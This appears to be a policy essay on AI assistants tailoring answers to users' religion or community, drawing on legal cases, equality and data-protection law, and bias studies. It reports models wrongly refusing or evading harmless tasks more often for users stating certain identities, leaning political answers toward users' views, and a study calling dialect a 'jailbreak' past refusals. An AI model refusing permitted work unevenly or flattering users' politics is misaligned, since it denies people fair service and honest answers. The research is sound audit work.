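Yaacov (2025) proposes in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* that a model learn the threshold first from philosophical writing on ethics, excluding relativism, and then from cases where a respectable principle leads to a wrong conclusion. For example, the model would learn that maximizing welfare doesn't justify killing one person for organs to save five. Under this proposal, a country could rank merit above equality, but no community could justify discrimination against a religious minority.

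This approach has the advantage of filtering arguments rather than subjects. A model could tell the 19-year-old that she owes her parents gratitude, but not that she has no say because she is a woman. The difficulty is choosing the philosophy, which Yaacov leaves for separate work. Yaacov has so far offered a design rather than a working system. Academic philosophers are also a small community with their own norms, and few of them have direct experience of seeking a divorce from a religious court.

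In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) take the bottom layer of their framework from Bernard Gert, an American philosopher who argued that all rational people share certain moral rules. Above it they put norms that vary by place, and then each user's preferences. Their review of 281 papers on alignment found that researchers often don't say whose values they mean. They acknowledge that theory can clarify what a value or a norm is but can't determine which ones should govern a system. For instance, their bottom layer prohibits coercion but doesn't settle whether a father coerces his daughter when he says her refusal will kill her grandmother.

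Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, offers the test that engineers could apply most easily. Behavior that affects others, including anything that bears on accuracy or safety, stays the same for everyone, while behavior that mainly affects the user may vary. For sensitive and value-laden subjects, which fall in between, the user must be able to see and correct what the system has inferred.

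Gârbacea allows emphasis to vary freely, but a change of emphasis is enough to push the 19-year-old's right to refuse down to the fifth paragraph. Because marriage is a sensitive subject, she would get the safeguards of the middle category, but these cover what the system believes about her, not where it places her rights in the answer.

A better approach would let the floor determine where some parts of an answer appear, as well as whether they appear. If missing a piece of information could cause the reader to lose a legal right or leave her in danger, the assistant should put it where a frightened person will see it. The position of everything else can vary. This would make some answers to devout users a little blunter than they would like, which seems acceptable.

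### Disciplining a child

A father tells an AI assistant that his eight-year-old son keeps lying. The father's church teaches that a loving parent physically punishes a child, and he asks how hard he may hit the boy.

The law on physical punishment by parents varies by country. Sweden banned it entirely in 1979, and more than 60 countries have followed, but many others still allow "reasonable" force. Human Rights Watch notes that Iraq's penal code lets parents discipline children "within limits prescribed by law or custom", so the community's practice helps set the legal limit. The UN's committee on children's rights holds that all physical punishment of children violates the children's rights convention.

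In *Williamson* (2005), teachers and parents from Christian schools in England argued that a ban on corporal punishment in schools infringed their religious freedom. They lost in the House of Lords. Lady Hale observed that nobody had represented the children in any of the courts. Justice Douglas had made a similar complaint about the Amish case in 1972. The person with the most at stake is also absent from the father's conversation.

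The floor requires the assistant to tell him the law where he lives, and that hitting can injure a child and is unlikely to stop the lying. Gershoff and Grogan-Kaylor's 2016 review, covering about 160,000 children, linked spanking with more aggression and worse relationships with parents, though such studies can't fully separate cause from effect. The assistant should not tell him how to hit, even where hitting is legal. Beyond these requirements, it can adapt its answer to a religious setting. It could draw on stories about honesty from his own scripture, or mention that many Christians read the rod as a shepherd's tool for guiding sheep. If the boy already has bruises, the assistant should tell the father that his son needs a doctor and that the hitting must stop.

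People will disagree about whether the floor should rule out light smacking, because many democracies permit it. The company can acknowledge that and still decline to coach parents in it. If the son asks whether his father is allowed to hit him with a belt, the assistant should tell him plainly what the law says and give him the number of a children's helpline, whatever settings his parents have chosen.

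### Refusing treatment on religious grounds

Jehovah's Witnesses believe that the Bible forbids blood transfusions. Universal rights often support this community's norm, because a competent adult may refuse treatment even if she will die without it. In *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Witness whose doctors had given her blood although she had refused it in writing.

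The refusal has to be her own, though. In *Re T*, an English case from 1992, a pregnant 20-year-old who had been hurt in a car accident refused a transfusion after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. When she asked hospital staff about alternatives, they gave her misleading reassurance. She later became critically ill, and the Court of Appeal held that the doctors could lawfully give her blood because her mother's influence and the poor information had undermined her refusal.

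Suppose a woman preparing for surgery asks an assistant what she should know about blood loss, and the assistant has guessed that she is a Jehovah's Witness. An assistant following a community default might tactfully describe only the alternatives to transfusion. That would repeat the hospital's error. She needs to know how likely she is to need blood, what the alternatives can and can't do, and that she might die without a transfusion. The assistant should also tell her that she may refuse, that she may change her mind at any time, and that she can ask to see the doctor alone. After that, it can help her write down her refusal as carefully as it would help anyone else with a medical form.

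The answer changes if the patient is her child. Courts in many countries will order a transfusion that a young child needs to survive, and the mother should know this before she decides what to tell the hospital. Cases involving teenagers are harder. In *A.C. v. Manitoba* (2009), Canada's Supreme Court upheld the law under which a judge had ordered a transfusion for a 14-year-old girl, but said that judges must give a young person's views more weight as she matures. An assistant can't judge a girl's maturity from a chat, but it can tell her that her opinion counts, that a judge may overrule it, and that she can ask for someone outside her family to speak for her.

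### Asking about leaving a faith

A married Hindu woman in India asks whether she can become a Christian. If her earlier questions show that she goes to temple, an assistant with a community default might treat her question as a crisis of faith and suggest a teacher who could help. She may want that, but it doesn't tell her whether she can convert.

She needs to know that she has the right to change her religion, and that some Indian states regulate conversion and may require her to notify an official. She might not expect that under the Hindu Marriage Act, a spouse's conversion to another religion is a ground for divorce. Her baptism could give her husband a case against her, so she should know this before she tells him.

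In a country that punishes apostasy, an assistant has to describe the law accurately to a user who asks about leaving her religion, even though the law violates her right to do so. Telling her only that everyone may choose their religion could get her arrested. The assistant should first warn her of the legal risk and advise her not to discuss the matter on an account or device that other people can read. It can add that international law recognizes her freedom to change her religion, but it should make clear that this won't protect her from arrest.

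The assistant shouldn't encourage her to leave or stay. If she asks what her tradition teaches about people who leave, it should answer accurately, including the parts that may frighten her and the views of scholars who dispute them. If her husband asks how he can tell whether she has stopped believing, the assistant can help him talk to her, but it shouldn't help him read her messages.

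## When different treatment becomes discrimination

Even when the same minimum standards apply to everyone, a community default gives people different answers because of their religion, ethnicity or beliefs. Many countries restrict when businesses can treat customers differently for those reasons.

Whether an answer counts as discrimination depends largely on why the user got it. If she asks for advice from within her faith, the assistant accommodates her by giving it, but if she gets that advice because the company has guessed her faith, the company imposes different treatment on her. A company that gives everybody the same answer does neither, but that answer may still suit some groups much better than others.

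A good way to tell accommodation from imposed treatment is to swap the users and see whether the reply changes. If an atheist who types "answer as a Muslim scholar would" gets the same reply as a Muslim who types it, the reply depends on the request, not on the user's religion. Products for a single faith usually pass this test too. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes several, including QuranGPT and Ask AiDeen, an assistant inside the app Muslim Pro. But if Mohammed and Martin type the same question into a general assistant and get different replies because of their names, the company has treated one of them differently because of a religion he may not have.

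### Equality law

Section 29 of Britain's *Equality Act 2010* applies to anyone who provides a service to the public, "for payment or not", so it probably covers a free chatbot. The provider may not discriminate by refusing the service, offering it on worse terms or causing the user "any other detriment". People without a religion are protected too. The *Equality Act 2010 handbook for advisers* (2020) explains that "religion" in the act includes a lack of religion.

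A provider discriminates directly if it treats somebody less favorably because of her religion, or a religion it wrongly thinks she has. Good intentions are no defense, as the *JFS* case showed. The company's best argument would be that its Muslim and Catholic defaults are different but equally good. The Court of Appeal rejected a similar argument in 2017 in a case about Al-Hijrah, an Islamic school in Birmingham that taught boys and girls separately from the age of nine, with lessons of the same quality. The court held that each pupil lost the chance to mix with the other sex, and that one sex's loss did not cancel the other's. By the same reasoning, a Catholic who never sees the general answer may have lost something even if a Muslim has too. But her case would be weaker than the pupils', because she can get the general answer by asking.

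Treating everyone identically can also break the act. A rule that puts one religious group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the provider can show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A believer might claim indirect discrimination if an assistant refers all users to therapists and never suggests a priest. Her claim looks weak if she can get religious advice by asking for it in one sentence. It would be stronger if the assistant refused to give religious advice at all.

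The *Equality Act 2010* does not oblige a company to offer a religious setting. According to the act's official notes, its duty to make reasonable adjustments is for disabled people, and its ban on harassment in services does not cover religion. Jews and Sikhs also count as ethnic groups, so a Sikh could claim racial harassment if a chatbot mocked his turban. A Catholic mocked for her rosary would have to rely on the ban on discrimination instead.

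California's Unruh Civil Rights Act entitles people of any religion or ancestry to full and equal services from businesses of every kind. In *Koire v. Metro Car Wash* (1985), the state's supreme court ruled against "Ladies' Day" discounts, even though the businesses meant no insult to men. In *White v. Square* (2019), the court let a bankruptcy lawyer sue an online payment company whose terms excluded his profession, even though he had never signed up. *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023) is probably the closest case to a community default. In it, an appeals court let a 48-year-old woman sue over tools that kept insurance advertisements from women and older people. Such claims generally require intentional discrimination, so a company that wrote a community default would be more exposed to them than one whose model had picked up a bias in training.

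Federal law is less likely to apply to an assistant. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids religious discrimination in places of public accommodation, which it defines as hotels, restaurants, theaters and similar places. In *Noah v. AOL Time Warner* (2003), a Muslim subscriber complained about abuse in chat rooms devoted to Islam, and a federal court in Virginia held that a chat room is not such a place. An 1866 law on contracts is not limited to such places, but it covers race and ancestry rather than religion. An AI company might also claim that its assistant's answers are its own speech. The Supreme Court accepted that argument from a wedding website designer in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023).

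The European Union forbids discrimination by ethnic origin in services, but its rules on religious discrimination cover only work. A 2008 proposal to close this gap stalled for years among the member states, which must agree unanimously. Some of them, including Germany, ban religious discrimination in many consumer contracts. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has interpreted the rule on ethnic discrimination broadly. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian power company had mounted electricity meters six or seven meters above the ground in a mainly Roma district and at normal height elsewhere. The court held that a shopkeeper there could complain of discrimination even though she was not Roma. People whom an AI assistant wrongly placed in an ethnic group could probably do the same.

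| Law | What is settled | What no court appears to have decided |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's Equality Act | Service providers may not treat people less favorably because of their religion or lack of one | Whether an accurate answer in a different order or tone is "less favorable" |
| California's Unruh Act | It covers online businesses and forbids intentional religious discrimination | Whether a company intends what its model infers without instructions |
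| US Title II | It forbids religious discrimination in the places it lists | Whether an AI assistant could ever be such a place |
| EU rules on services | They forbid ethnic discrimination | When a guess about religion is also a guess about ethnicity |

### When a guess is sensitive data

European data protection law restricts guessing a user's religion or ethnic origin, even if the user gets a good answer. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies to process personal data "revealing" religious or philosophical beliefs or ethnic origin, unless an exception applies. For a general assistant, the most likely exception is explicit consent, which a user doesn't give by accepting the ordinary terms of service.

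A case about Lithuanian officials determines whether Article 9 covers a religion that nobody has stated. People who ran publicly funded bodies had to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission put most of each declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20, the CJEU observed that such names can reveal a person's sexual orientation and held that Article 9 protects data of this kind. According to *EU court*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, data is covered if someone can work out the sensitive fact from it by comparison or deduction. Another law firm's summary, Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*, includes religious beliefs among the facts that the ruling protects.

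The 19-year-old's questions about a fast and about how to address a clergyman could together reveal her religion in this way. The company can't defend itself by pointing out that its classifier is often wrong, because the same court said in a 2023 case against Meta that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. In 2024 the court held that orders for medicines are health data even if the medicines are only probably for the customer.

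A stored label such as "observant Muslim" therefore falls under Article 9. No court appears to have decided whether Article 9 also covers a guess that exists only in a model's internal activity. Read literally, the rulings might cover almost every long conversation, since few people can chat for a year without revealing what they believe, so judges will probably have to set a limit.

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 9 in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited the article to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, undoing much of C-184/20, but the Commission left that out of its formal proposal. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains that the Commission did propose an exception for sensitive data that end up in AI training sets. The digital-rights campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that this exception would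 also weaken protection for inferred data. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that by March a draft compromise among the member states had dropped several of the changes to the GDPR but had not resolved those on AI.

The package then split. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that the half amending the AI Act reached provisional agreement on 7 May, and the National Law Review reported in July that it was in force. The exception to Article 9 is in the other half, so the amendments that took effect in 2026 seem to have left the article unchanged. The exception would do little for a community default anyway, because the Commission drafted it for stray data that a company can't easily remove, and wanted companies to keep such data from shaping a model's answers.

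Some AI researchers treat inferring a user's religion as a skill. *LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,936 questions whose best answers depend on something the user revealed in an unrelated conversation, such as age, health or religion. In one, the user asks for good nacho toppings, and the model should work out from old chats what the user's religion allows. Reading the user's past messages raised GPT-5.4-mini's score across all the attributes only from 47 to 51 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 43 to 57. Both scored about 95 per cent when told the relevant fact. The users were fictional, and the researchers wanted to expose failures rather than encourage profiling. But in Europe, a product built to pass this test would need explicit consent. An assistant could instead ask "Is there anything you don't eat?" and suggest better toppings without inferring the user's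 religion.

### What tests have found so far

Models already treat people differently, whatever their makers intend. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) gave models 2,700 short biographies of invented users, followed by questions from national election surveys. The biographies varied the user's politics, race, gender, age and education, but not religion. The models had to answer on a five-point scale, but sometimes declined.

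| Model | Declined, conservative user | Declined, neutral user | Declined, liberal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) | 25.5% | 11.9% | 16.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 13.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 34.6% | 33.3% | 21.2% |

GPT-6 Luna, another 2026 model, declined to answer only 2.4 per cent of the time, and its rates for different groups differed by no more than five percentage points. Haiku 5.5 declined to answer white users most often, at 22 per cent, and it declined 72 per cent of all questions about abortion. Declining to rate abortion policy from 1 to 5 is hardly a denial of service, and many users would prefer that a model decline.

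The answers the models did give are more troubling. When liberals and conservatives asked the same questions, Haiku 5.5's answers to the two groups differed by 0.61 points and GPT-6 Luna's by 0.68, with each group getting answers closer to its own politics. In effect, the models applied a mild community default that probably nobody wrote. Race affected the answers much less than politics did.

A user's stated race had a larger effect on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from 2025. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked it to complete about 2,200 sentence openings from Wikipedia. It failed 7.5 percentage points more often for a user who said he was Black than for one who said he was white. Nearly all the failures were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Qwen3-VL 8B, the other model they tested, never refused.

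Haq and Saldías also wrote the instructions in African American English without stating a race. The model evaded 630 times when the user said he was Black, 116 times when he used the dialect, and 95 times when he used standard English and said nothing about himself. These counts suggest that stating the identity raised evasions far above the ordinary level. Haq and Saldías concluded instead that dialect works as a "jailbreak" that gets past the model's refusals, but the dialect did not reduce evasions below that level. The effect of stating an identity is a problem for settings that users fill in themselves, because a woman who states her religion might get worse service than one who keeps it to herself.

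For religion, the evidence on refusals is older and less direct. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 open models by telling them to take on a persona and then do harmless classification tasks, such as judging how polite a text was. On average, the models wrongly refused 8.3 per cent of the time as a Muslim, 5.6 per cent as a Christian and 4.5 per cent as an atheist. Refusing to do a task as a Muslim may differ from refusing to help a Muslim user. The choice of model and task affected refusals more than the persona did, and some of the newer models almost never refused. No published test appears to have measured how often the current leading models refuse users of different stated religions.

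Certain groups appear more often in abusive prompts, and some gaps also shrink when researchers correct for this. After such a correction, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found gaps of at most 1.16 percentage points in Llama 3 8B and 2.16 in Teuken, a European model.

An assistant can treat people unequally even if they never use it. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B to write abuse about 41 groups. Among religious groups, the models refused most often to insult Jews and Muslims and least often to insult Taoists.

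Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, tested consumer chatbots on religion in everyday advice. In mid-2025 they had the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok write 432 emails from a financial adviser to a client, and judged only 12 to 18 per cent of them free of religious bias, depending on the chatbot. These figures overstate the problem, because they counted any religious language as bias and 15 of the 16 pairings of adviser and client named a religion. The emails to clients whose religion the prompt left blank are more telling. In 21 of 27 combinations of chatbot, product and adviser's faith, these emails still brought in the adviser's religion as if the client shared it, much as an assistant might apply a husband's religion to his wife.

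### The same question from two users

An AI assistant accommodates a user when it applies the norms of a faith whose guidance the user has requested. It imposes different treatment when it applies those norms to someone who asks the same question without mentioning a faith, only because that person's name sounds religious.

| Question | Asked for guidance from a faith | Only has the name |
|---|---|---|
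| "How much can I drink at a wedding and still drive in the morning?" | Islam: most scholars forbid alcohol; ways to decline a toast; the safety facts | How slowly the body clears alcohol, and why to leave a wide margin |
| "Which contraceptive is most reliable?" | Catholicism: the Church's teaching and the methods it accepts, with failure rates for all the main methods | Failure rates for all the main methods |
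| "What should I think about before marrying someone of another faith?" | Orthodox Judaism: what rabbis say about the marriage and the children, and how other Jewish movements differ | Law, relatives and children, with an offer to answer from within a faith |

Suppose the woman asking when she can drive after drinking is called Fátima. Many Portuguese Catholics have that name, after the town where three children reported seeing the Virgin Mary. If the assistant takes her for a Muslim and explains how to refuse champagne, she still doesn't know when she can drive. A Muslim named Fatima who drinks would be no better off, because she would get a reminder of a rule she already knew instead of an answer.

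The contraception question has higher stakes. Fewer than one in 100 women who use an implant become pregnant within a year, compared with about 2 to 23 in 100 who use the fertility-awareness methods that the Church accepts. A woman who asked for Catholic guidance needs these numbers as much as anyone, since she may want to follow the teaching and still avoid pregnancy. If the assistant left out the implant because a user was called Bernadette, she would have a strong direct discrimination complaint in Britain.

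The marriage question already involves religion, so the assistant can offer Rachel Cohen a religious answer without relying on her name, as long as it makes the same offer to Rachel Smith.

One borderline case is a user who wrote "as a Catholic" in a question about Lent last March and now asks about contraception. She stated her religion, but for another purpose. The assistant should give her the general answer and mention that it can also explain Catholic teaching, an offer it could reasonably make to anyone who asks the same question.

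### Is an open default easier to audit?

Defenders of community defaults can reply that without them, differences in treatment would remain but be hidden. Models already lean towards their users' politics and sometimes give evasive answers to people who state their race. Outsiders can at least read, test and object to a written default, whereas researchers find a hidden bias only if they think to look for it.

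This is a good argument for publishing any default that a company has, but a weaker one for having a default at all. The court ruled against the Ladies' Day discount even though the sign advertised it openly. Writing the policy down would also make it easier to prove that the company intended the difference in treatment, and the model's existing biases would remain.

A single general default is easier to audit than a set of community defaults. An auditor can change only the user's name or stated religion and treat any consistent difference in the answers as a fault, unless the law treats the two users differently. With community defaults, the auditor must first decide which differences the company meant to create. If users with Muslim names got a shelter's number less often, the company could say that its policy was to suggest an imam instead.

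Such an audit is well within a company's means. Suppose the assistant refuses one group with probability *p*₁ and another with probability *p*₂. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, an auditor needs about this many replies per group:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For refusal rates of 2 and 3 per cent, that is about 3,800 replies per group.

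The audit has to count refusals, though, and some audits don't. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) criticizes tests of bias that discard refusals before scoring the remaining answers. If a model refuses 5 of 100 questions from Christians and 25 of 100 from Muslims, and answers the others equally well, such a test finds no bias. The paper's evidence of uneven refusals comes from one small model, but the flaw would affect a test of any model that sometimes refuses. An audit that only reads the answers would also miss differences such as slower replies for some users or a switch to a different model.

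An auditor can run all these checks with invented users, so the company can find out whether it treats believers fairly without learning any real person's religion.
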